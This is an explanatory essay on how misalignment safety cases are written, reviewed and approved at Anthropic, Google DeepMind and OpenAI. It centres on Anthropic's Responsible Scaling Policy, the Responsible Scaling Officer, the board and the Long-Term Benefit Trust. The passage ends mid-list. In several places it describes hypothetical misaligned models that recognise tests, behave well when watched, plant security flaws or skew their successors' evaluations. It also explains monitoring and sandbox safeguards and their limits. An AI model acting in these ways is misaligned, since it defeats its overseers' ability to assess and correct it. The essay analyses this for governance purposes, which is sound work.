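# Who approves misalignment safety cases at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

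## What a misalignment safety case is and what approving one means

A misalignment safety case is a written argument that an AI model will not cause a catastrophe through its own behaviour. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, possibly while hiding that it is doing so. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the companies building the most capable models, all now write such arguments. In each company, some person or committee must decide whether the argument is good enough for the work to go ahead. The companies mostly set the rules for that decision themselves. Each has published a safety framework, meaning a policy on severe risks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

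Anthropic and Google DeepMind first used their frameworks mainly against misuse, which is harm that people do with a model's help, such as building a biological weapon. A misaligned model could cause harm without any person intending it. For example, if a model that a company's engineers rely on to write code and run experiments had picked up the wrong aims in training, it could plant a flaw in the company's security or skew the tests that its successor has to pass. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic described such risks as ones that "initiate from the model's own behavior". For more capable future models, it promised an "affirmative case" that would name the most pressing of these risks and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

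*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. A safe system can still carry some risk, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable. Whoever approves a case therefore accepts that the argument is sound and also accepts, largely on other people's behalf, the residual risk, which is whatever risk remains once the safeguards are in place. Someone could find the argument sound and still be unwilling to accept that risk.

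### Why a test score does not settle it

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible safety arguments into four types: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe; the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one; it could do harm but is trustworthy; or, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers vouch for it. Inability is the easiest to check and needs little more than a test. If a model cannot carry out a long sabotage plan even when researchers coax it to try, its aims hardly matter. But this argument stops working as models improve. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models now do so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests no longer show the limits of their ability.

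If a safety case can't show that the model is unable to cause serious harm, the approver has to judge what the model would do when it thinks nobody is watching. Test results are limited evidence of this, because a misaligned model that recognises a test has reason to behave well and could pass just as an aligned one would. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often tell tests apart from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

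Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates the kind of argument an approver reads instead of a score. Its misalignment argument has eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". This claim rests on four others. According to two of them, experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment unlikely. According to the other two, experience with deliberately bad training processes and a look at the training the company actually used each make it somewhat unlikely.

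Four moderate reassurances add up to a strong one only if they are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, hypothetically, that a misaligned model had a 30% chance of slipping past each of four checks. If the checks fail independently, its chance of slipping past all four is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. If a single blind spot defeats all four together, such as the model being able to tell when it is under test, the chance stays at 30%. Anthropic lists something close to this among the limitations of its own argument, saying that awareness of evaluations may be more widespread than it believes. The approver cannot determine from the test results alone where between 0.8% and 30% the true chance lies.

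Informed outsiders can accept a conclusion and still doubt the argument for it. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but judged several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has that evidence when deciding whether to launch a model. METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's separate argument that the same model posed very little risk by automating research. In its original review, posted in May, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

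The final answer is also expressed in words. Anthropic's misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low" between its first and second Risk Reports, as ai.rud.is pointed out, and somebody had to decide that "low" was acceptable. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that the company's assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

### What each company writes

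The three companies use different documents for this job, and not all of them carry the name "safety case".

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the risks of its models and why it considers those risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the rules for these reports. The version cited here is 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as the newest on 2 December 2026. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and the riskier of its internal ones. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every launch, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

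Google DeepMind does use the term, and requires a safety case when a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level". This is its name for a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a framework demands more safeguards or a safety case. A model reaches the lower "Tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness when Google can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards. At that level the framework calls for a residual risk assessment but not a safety case. This is a little odd, since no other threshold in the framework describes misalignment so directly. It may be because the rule that a governance body must approve a safety case applied to misuse when Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced it.

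Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI staff write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Since September 2026, they have also written safety cases for training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes such safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so what staff write today may not yet qualify as safety cases.

### Training, internal use and release

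A case can support three separate decisions: to keep training a model, to let the company's own staff and systems use it (internal deployment), or to release it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the decisions in much the same way.

For misuse, release matters most because that is when people outside the company get access to the model. A misaligned model could do harm earlier, because working inside the company can give it much more access to code and training systems than a chat window would. Anthropic expects the near-term danger to come mostly from AI systems that the big AI companies use heavily themselves, since those systems could tamper with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety. A safety case that reaches its approver a week before launch may therefore arrive months after the riskiest use began.

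The companies' requirements cover different stages of development and deployment. Google requires approval for external deployment and for "high-risk" internal deployment, such as using a model to automate machine learning research, but not for further development. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI's newer training cases cover every frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic uses its Risk Reports to explain its decisions about both development and deployment. If staff start using a riskier model internally between two reports, the company uses the next report to review how they made that decision.

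Feakins and colleagues think much of the AI literature on safety cases starts too late, at the finished model, and so leaves out the decisions that shaped the model. They argue that an aerospace system is safe to deploy because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and that a test record without crashes is only part of the argument for its safety.

### Four roles, and why engineers keep them apart

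Each decision involves four roles. An author gathers the evidence and writes the argument. A reviewer looks for flaws in it. A decider approves or rejects it, and an overseer monitors the decider and may have the power to intervene.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff write the reports, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient. Company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the process. At Anthropic, the decision normally belongs to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) sit above them. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect part of the board. Google's framework assigns the decision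 to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it.

Safety engineers want someone other than the author to review a safety case because people who have built an argument want it to work, and after a while they stop seeing the gaps. Feakins and colleagues use the phrase "paper safety" for cases that have become bureaucratic rubber-stamping. In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's recent safety case should have caught the design flaws behind the fire. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the case and left many hazards open or unclassified. The Ministry of Defence team accepted it, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without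 having read the reports. Everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for decades.

The Nimrod safety case had an author, a reviewer and a decision-maker from three separate organisations, so this division of roles would have looked fine on an organisation chart.

Large companies, especially banks, often arrange this separation as "three lines of defence", and Jonas Schuett applied the structure to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the research and product teams, who build the model and are responsible for its risks. The second is the risk and safety staff, who advise and challenge those teams. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board and checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs. The structure fits AI companies awkwardly because the people best able to judge an argument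 about alignment tend to be alignment researchers, who may well have helped to train the model. Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this review is hardly independent, since Claude is the company's own model.

### Four questions for every body

Independence, for a body that reviews or approves safety cases, is a matter of how far its members, interests, information and staff stand apart from the people who want the model to proceed. A title like "safety committee" reveals little about that. Four questions get further:

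1. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them? A safety officer whom the CEO can dismiss has a reason to pick battles carefully.
2. What do the members gain from a launch? Shares are the obvious answer, but bonuses and professional standing count too.
3. Does the body see the evidence first-hand, with staff of its own to check it? The alternative is a summary from the people who wrote the case.
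4. Does its "no" bind, and who can reverse it? Some bodies can only advise.

Approvers often lack either financial independence or direct knowledge of the evidence. Trustees who own no shares may depend on executives for everything they know about a model. A research executive who knows the evidence well may own equity that would become more valuable after a successful launch.

### An invented model and three ways around a "no"

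Suppose one of these companies has trained Larch, a hypothetical model that can do the work of the company's entire AI research staff at about the same cost. At Anthropic, Larch crosses the threshold for automated research, which a model meets if it could fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model meets Google's version if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. At OpenAI, assume that staff rate Larch "Critical".

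Larch has done well on its alignment tests, although in a few transcripts it said that it was probably being tested. An earlier model wrote some of those tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems at this level of ability may do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so analysts should allow that key evidence may be suspect. The safety case rates the risk "low", and one reviewer disagrees. Reinforcement learning continues, the research teams want thousands of copies of Larch working on the next model by Monday, and the product team wants a public release within two months. A competitor is about to launch something similar, so the product team argues from marginal risk, saying that Larch would add little to the danger that other developers' models already create.

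An override is any way of going ahead with internal deployment after the body responsible for the decision has said no. There are three kinds. One is for the company's leaders to overrule the body, which at least leaves a recorded "no" and a person who rejected it.

They can also avoid asking. If someone classes Larch as a minor update to a model that has already passed, or classes the planned use as low-risk, the review may never be required. Such judgements are a routine part of the frameworks. Google decides for itself whether a new version differs enough to need a new assessment, and Anthropic decides whether an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed.

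Or they can change the rule, for instance by redefining the threshold so that Larch falls below it. Such a change can be honest, since a badly drawn threshold needs redrawing. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July, explaining the second time that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the text of a change may not show whether the company was fixing a bad threshold or getting its model under it. It helps to know whether the company made the change before or after it had the model's results, and who had to agree to it.

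## Anthropic: how the Responsible Scaling Officer and the CEO decide

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that depend on it. The policy is voluntary. Anthropic rewrote the whole document as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July.

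### What starts a review

Most reviews happen on a regular cycle, when Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports. Each report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days earlier. Between reports, a much more capable public model calls for a separate analysis. So does an internal model if Anthropic determines that its misalignment or automated-research risks "significantly exceed" those of earlier models, and the company then has 30 days to publish.

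Those 30 days start with the determination, not when staff begin using the model, so staff could use a model for some time before outsiders read anything about its risks. If nobody makes the determination, the 30 days never start. Anthropic has given up some of this discretion. Any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically counts as riskier and belongs in the next Risk Report.

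For other internal models, someone has to interpret "significantly". The RSO's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the RSO, who approves risk assessments, also has a large say in whether the company needs one.

### From draft to approval

Under the policy, "internal subject matter experts" do the drafting, but no team is named. Anthropic then has to "solicit" internal feedback to identify weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and it will "usually" ask trusted outsiders as well. The policy doesn't require the internal reviewers to be separate from the drafters, or the drafters to act on any feedback they receive.

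In practice, Anthropic has used a more definite reviewer, its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's claims about alignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review, which Anthropic published with the report. The pilot was a rehearsal, though, and Anthropic based no decision under the policy on it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the stress-testing team the unredacted text of its risk update on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview.

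Fairly few people are involved, and at least one has helped write both a case and the rules for judging cases. Holden Karnofsky was one of the pilot's four authors and later led the development of version 3.0, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

The CEO and the RSO receive the draft, the internal feedback and any outside comments for "final review and approval". Once they have approved the report, they "promptly share" it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the feedback and their decision. The policy includes no step for consulting the board before they decide, although it uses the word "consult" for choosing outside reviewers. If a decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must explicitly approve it. Otherwise, nobody except the CEO and the RSO has to know about the decision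 before the model proceeds.

Staff learn more than the public does. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and everyone with regular clearance receives a lightly redacted one. Before July 2026, Anthropic promised all of them the unredacted report, but it said some of the material had become too sensitive for that as the company grew. In the published version, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. It does not promise to publish the internal feedback or to reveal whether either approver had doubts.

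The steps for drafting, feedback and joint approval apply to Risk Reports, but the policy sets no such steps for the separate analyses that come between reports, when many models launch. Launch decisions made between reports fall under a general duty of the RSO, who is responsible for "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions" on the basis of the company's risk assessments. The description of that duty doesn't mention the CEO, so on paper the RSO may be the only named approver of an ordinary launch, though it is hard to imagine a big launch going ahead without the CEO.

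A Risk Report goes to both the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the CEO for approval, so the most natural reading is that both must agree and either could block it. But the policy has no rule for a deadlock. A CEO who wanted to go ahead could argue that the head of the company has the final word, and the RSO could not point to a clause that settles the matter.

### What version 2 asked of the same two people

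Version 2, which Anthropic used from October 2024 until February 2026, also gave the decision to the CEO and the RSO, but on a narrower question. After testing a model, staff compiled a Capability Report. According to the wording reproduced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the report had to make "an affirmative case" that the model was sufficiently far from the relevant capability threshold and recommend what to do about deployment. The report then went to the CEO and the RSO. The final text of version 2, from May 2025, described two acceptable positions. Either the model was far enough below the thresholds, or it had passed one and the company had put the required safeguards in place.

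Anthropic had promised an affirmative case on misalignment for its more capable models, and this was required once a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning that it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The requirement never took effect. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident about this and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a sabotage report for the model, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

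Every Risk Report now has to analyse misalignment, whether or not any model has crossed a threshold. The new rule is broader than the old one and applies earlier, but it requires less. Version 2 would have required Anthropic to explain how it had brought the risk down to an acceptable level. The closest equivalent in version 3.4 is a "strong argument" that AI systems will not cause a catastrophe, but that is among the recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. The CEO and the RSO now decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the benefits justify the risks, and they could approve a report in which Anthropic acknowledges that the risk is high.

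One of Anthropic's reasons for the change was that the old rules discouraged honesty. According to Williams and Freund, crossing a threshold could bring very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Critics dispute whether this justified the change.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

For Anthropic's August report, the two approvers had to judge an internal model that staff were already using but the public had not seen. The report's coverage date was 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's most capable system on that date was this internal model, "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5.

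In the misalignment argument, Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it knows about, hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does. For each, it makes one claim about how likely or harmful the misalignment is and another about whether its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
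|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, in some contexts only | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, throughout the model's behaviour | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The remaining claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the company has considered the right threats, and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

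The bottom row is the most worrying because Anthropic thinks its safeguards would only be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were thoroughly misaligned. These safeguards include monitoring what models do inside the company, reviewing the code they write, and using sandboxes, which are closed-off environments that limit what a model can reach. For this kind of misalignment, the approvers depend mostly on the claim that it does not exist, which rests on the four partial reassurances that might all fail together.

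Before the overall rating rose from "very low" to "low", the April 2026 update on Mythos Preview called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Outside evaluators at METR later reviewed the misalignment section.

The report also describes a review process before internal deployment. Claude reviewed the risk assessment in 24 minutes, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), though a review that fast isn't necessarily shallow when an AI model does it.

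Anthropic also reported lapses, and *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists several that bear directly on the misalignment case. In one, the company trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run. In another, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic argues in part that its training was unlikely to produce a misaligned model and that its monitoring would catch one. Each lapse is an exception to one of those claims, and the approvers had to decide how much the exceptions mattered.

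The policy gave that decision to the CEO and the RSO. It does not require the published report to include their signatures or individual reasons, so outside readers see the company's conclusion but have to trust that the two deliberated well.

### A threshold crossed without a model

Three months later, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. In a document dated 9 November, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

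As Zinner points out, both can be true. One way to meet the threshold is with a model that could replace the company's research staff. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI to double the pace of progress, which does not depend on any particular model.

Under the stricter rules in version 3.4 of the policy, a Risk Report needs outside review if it covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. By November, Anthropic had crossed the threshold as a company, but it did not consider any of its public models to have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the July models had crossed an early warning threshold. The policy gives the RSO judgement calls such as whether the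 stricter rules now apply.

### Who the approvers are, and what they stand to gain

In October 2024, Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, also a co-founder, who was chief technology officer. Anthropic's public log of policy changes lists no successor to Kaplan up to May 2026, but the policy does not name the RSO, so an unannounced change is possible.

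Besides approving models, the RSO proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources, and handles reports of violations. Kaplan is both RSO and chief science officer, which blurs the first two of the three lines of defence, because he helps lead the science that goes into the models and then decides whether they are safe enough.

The policy describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff" and does not specify who makes the appointment, how long it lasts or who can end it. An RSO who refused to approve an important model would therefore have no guaranteed term. A co-founder probably has more standing to resist than an ordinary employee, which is an argument for appointing someone like Kaplan. The CEO, Amodei, answers to the board. He sits on it and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it, but the trust elects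 the directors who are to make up its majority.

Both men have a financial stake in the outcome. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a Nasdaq listing, describes a company through which the seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The special share that carries those votes pays nothing, but any ordinary shares the founders own have economic value, which a delayed or cancelled model could reduce. The two approvers would also be judging work they have spent years of their careers on, and that may matter as much as the money.

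The RSO and the CEO are well placed to understand the evidence, more so than most directors, because they see the full report and the criticism of it and could question the researchers themselves. But the policy gives the RSO no separate staff to check the drafters' facts, so both approvers depend on the company knowing what its own systems are doing. Anthropic has not always known this. Constantin reports that it ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its filters for bioweapon content were off, and that it downgraded its own February verdict. That failure concerned misuse, but a misalignment case could be wrong for the same reason if, for example, the monitoring it describes did not cover every agent.

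A refusal by the Responsible Scaling Officer and the CEO does bind the company. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is the clearest sign so far that a chief executive will sometimes stop despite strong commercial reasons to continue. However, pausing public release does not by itself stop staff from using a model internally. Since April, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it, and the company can also choose when to end such a voluntary pause.

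The policy gives no direct argument for leaving the final decision to these two people, but Anthropic has explained some related choices. In version 2, it dropped the idea of having the board approve its tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often for that to be practical. It also writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate, but that no well-established organisations yet exist to review reports like its own, which would explain why the executives decide for now.

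This explains why outsiders don't decide. It is a less convincing reason for leaving out the board, which already exists and receives the reports. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. They thought this would burden the company relatively little and make it more accountable.

### Larch goes through the steps

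The research teams want thousands of copies of Larch, the hypothetical model, working on its successor by Monday. This is large-scale autonomous research, so Larch counts as a riskier internal model. Anthropic would have to publish an analysis within 30 days of making that determination and include Larch in its next Risk Report, but it would not have to publish anything by Monday.

Before then, Larch goes through the company's review for internal deployment, and the RSO has to approve its use. The safety case rates the risk "low", and the one reviewer who disagrees has written down why. In a full Risk Report, that objection would go to the CEO and the RSO. Neither would have to respond to it, and they could approve the report however many reviewers objected. Reinforcement learning can continue in the meantime, since the policy doesn't require training to stop while they decide.

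Suppose the RSO says no and Amodei wants to go ahead. Amodei has no explicit power to overrule the RSO, but he could argue that a chief executive has the final say, or look for a different RSO. Someone might also suggest having engineers glance at each batch of Larch's experiments, so that the research is no longer "fully autonomous" and the automatic rule no longer applies. The RSO would have to decide on that too. Changing the threshold would be harder, because the CEO and the RSO propose policy changes together and the board has to approve them.

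Suppose instead that both are inclined to say yes. Anthropic has promised to delay a model like Larch until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a similar model. As the product team pointed out, a competitor is about to launch one, so this promise doesn't apply. Anthropic has also promised to meet its competitors' standard, but only if it has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument themselves.

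The drafters also have a reason to leave the competitor out of the safety case. If they argue that Larch is acceptable because other companies' models are just as dangerous, and that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. If they argue instead that the risk is low, the CEO and the RSO can approve it on their own, and the directors and trustees may not read the reviewer's objection until Larch has been in use for weeks.

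## Anthropic: what the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can stop

Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide most questions of model risk before the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) hear about them. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the two bodies a veto in only one situation. Otherwise, they receive information and have power over who runs the company, which takes longer to have an effect. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was therefore generous in counting them among the policy's "veto points" for big advances in capability.

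| Power | The board | The Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a Risk Report | Only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision | The same |
| Being told | After the executives approve a report | After the executives approve a report, plus regular briefings |
| Outside review of a report | Gives advice on the choice of reviewer | Can request a review, and must approve the reviewer |
| Replacing the CEO | Directors can do it by a vote | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

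The board also has a power under company law, separate from the safety policy. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so its directors can overrule its executives on any business decision. A majority of directors could order staff to stop using a model at any time. The trustees cannot give that order themselves and would have to find directors willing to give it.

### When both bodies must say yes

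The board and the LTBT have a veto in only one case. If an argument from marginal risk "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", Anthropic requires "explicit approval of the Risk Report by the Board and LTBT" in addition to approval by the CEO and the RSO.

There is good reason to treat this argument differently from a claim that a model is safe, which researchers can check against evidence about the model. The claim that a dangerous model is acceptable because other companies' models are just as dangerous is partly a judgement about competition, and executives who are trying to beat those companies are badly placed to make that judgement alone.

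Under the policy, Anthropic has to document more if it determines that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead "based partly" on marginal risk. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It needs approval from the board and the Trust only if this analysis plays a "major role" in the decision. Williams and Freund, describing version 3.0, wrote that the two bodies had to approve any report where the decision was partly based on marginal risk, which would cover more cases than the current wording does.

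Someone therefore has to decide whether an argument's role is major or only partial. The policy does not assign that decision to anyone specifically, but interpreting the policy is one of the RSO's duties, so the RSO may end up deciding whether their own approval is sufficient.

Suppose Anthropic admits in its safety case for the hypothetical model Larch that the risk is high, but argues that a competitor is about to expose the world to much the same danger anyway. The CEO, the RSO and every director approve, but the trustees refuse. "The Board and LTBT" most naturally means that both must agree, so on that reading the trustees have blocked the report.

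The policy is much less clear about what should happen next. It has no deadline for the vote, no appeal and no procedure for settling a disagreement between the two bodies. It also doesn't require staff to stop using a model they started using before the vote. Thousands of copies of Larch could already be working on its successor, and the executives might argue that the refusal applies only to new steps, such as the public release, while the trustees would presumably disagree.

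Two features of Risk Reports make this harder. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, so rejecting a report could in theory mean rejecting models that customers already depend on. And the approval clause mentions only Risk Reports. If Larch launched between reports, with a separate analysis that relied on marginal risk, Anthropic could argue that it did not need approval from the board and the Trust until the next full report, which might be months away.

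After a refusal, the executives could add safeguards and try again. They could also rewrite the case to depend less on the competitor, decide that marginal risk no longer played a major role, and approve it themselves. If the evidence had not changed, this would get around the refusal, though an honest revision could look much the same from outside.

The August 2026 report estimates both absolute and marginal risk, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted with approval. Including a marginal analysis does not by itself give the board or the Trust a vote. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "low", and a company that considers a risk low has little need to justify it by pointing to competitors. The veto is therefore most likely to matter when Anthropic itself acknowledges that the risk is high.

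### What version 3.2 added

Anthropic strengthened the Trust's position on 29 April 2026 with version 3.2 of the policy. The trustees can now request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must arrange it. The review can be public or private. Anthropic also needs the trustees' approval for its choice of external reviewers, but only has to consult the board. The policy now requires regular briefings for the Trust on subjects including model training, capability tests and safeguards.

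External review gives the trustees a way to check what the executives tell them. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers see the report with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. They assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They can publish their criticisms, except for confidential details.

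Such a review can be critical of the company. METR had access to non-public material when it criticised the February report's argument about automated research. Trustees with no background in machine learning would struggle to find the same gaps in that argument on their own.

The timing of the external review is less helpful. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. In the ordinary process, the executives have already approved the report by then. In the marginal-risk process, directors and trustees could be asked to vote while the reviewers are still reading. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the external review before the two bodies consider a report, and may require this later. Until it requires this, the trustees can wait for the review before voting, since the policy sets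 no deadline for their vote.

The Trust had not asked for a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least ask for one next time. METR reviewed the misalignment section, so the trustees may have thought another review would add little. But Anthropic arranges such reviews voluntarily and could choose not to. Using the Trust's power to ask for a review once would also show everyone how it works.

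The board and the Trust can each also declare the public version of a report "significantly redacted", which meets one of the two conditions for a compulsory external review. The other condition is that the model counts as "highly capable", and neither body has a special say over that. The policy promises the board, but not the Trust, quarterly updates on staff reports of possible violations and prompt notice of any substantiated violation that involves a material safety risk.

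### Who sits on the board

Anthropic created the Trust mainly to influence the board. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit at "key junctures" when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. Anthropic created a class of shares, Class T, that only the Trust holds.

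The Trust now has a single Class T share, which pays nothing and has no vote on ordinary stockholder business. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the share generally lets the Trust elect and remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the authorised seats on the board.

A majority of the seats is not always a majority of the people sitting in them. In early October 2026, shortly before the company filed to list its shares, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out the seven seats as follows:

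- Common stockholders elected Dario Amodei, the CEO, and Daniela Amodei, the president.
- Holders of voting preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi.
- The Trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the CEO of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May.

That left three directors appointed by the Trust and three others. Under the company's charter at the time, the CEO could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so for about five months the Trust's directors could not have outvoted Amodei and the other two on whether to stop a model. Amodei would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied motion would have failed anyway. The trustees could have given their directors a majority by filling the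 seat.

Even on a full board, the directors chosen by the Trust do not take orders from it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They can therefore legally turn down a profitable model, but they could also weigh the same considerations and let it go ahead.

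To stop a model this way, the trustees have to learn about the problem, agree that it is serious, and persuade the directors. If that fails, they have to remove some directors, find replacements and wait for the new board to act. This process could work against a CEO who took unacceptable risks for a year, but it is unlikely to stop Larch before Monday, when the research teams want their copies.

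According to loops, Anthropic's charter required the company to notify the Trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the Trust could use its directors to prevent them. Under the safety policy, Anthropic promises to share ordinary risk decisions with the Trust, but only after the executives have made them.

### Who the trustees are

Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company", according to Anthropic's announcement that Ben Bernanke had joined. Trustees serve one-year terms, so one who loses the others' confidence may not be given another. Any rule for removing a trustee mid-term would be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

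The Trust has five seats. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, four were filled in late October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine heads a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June.
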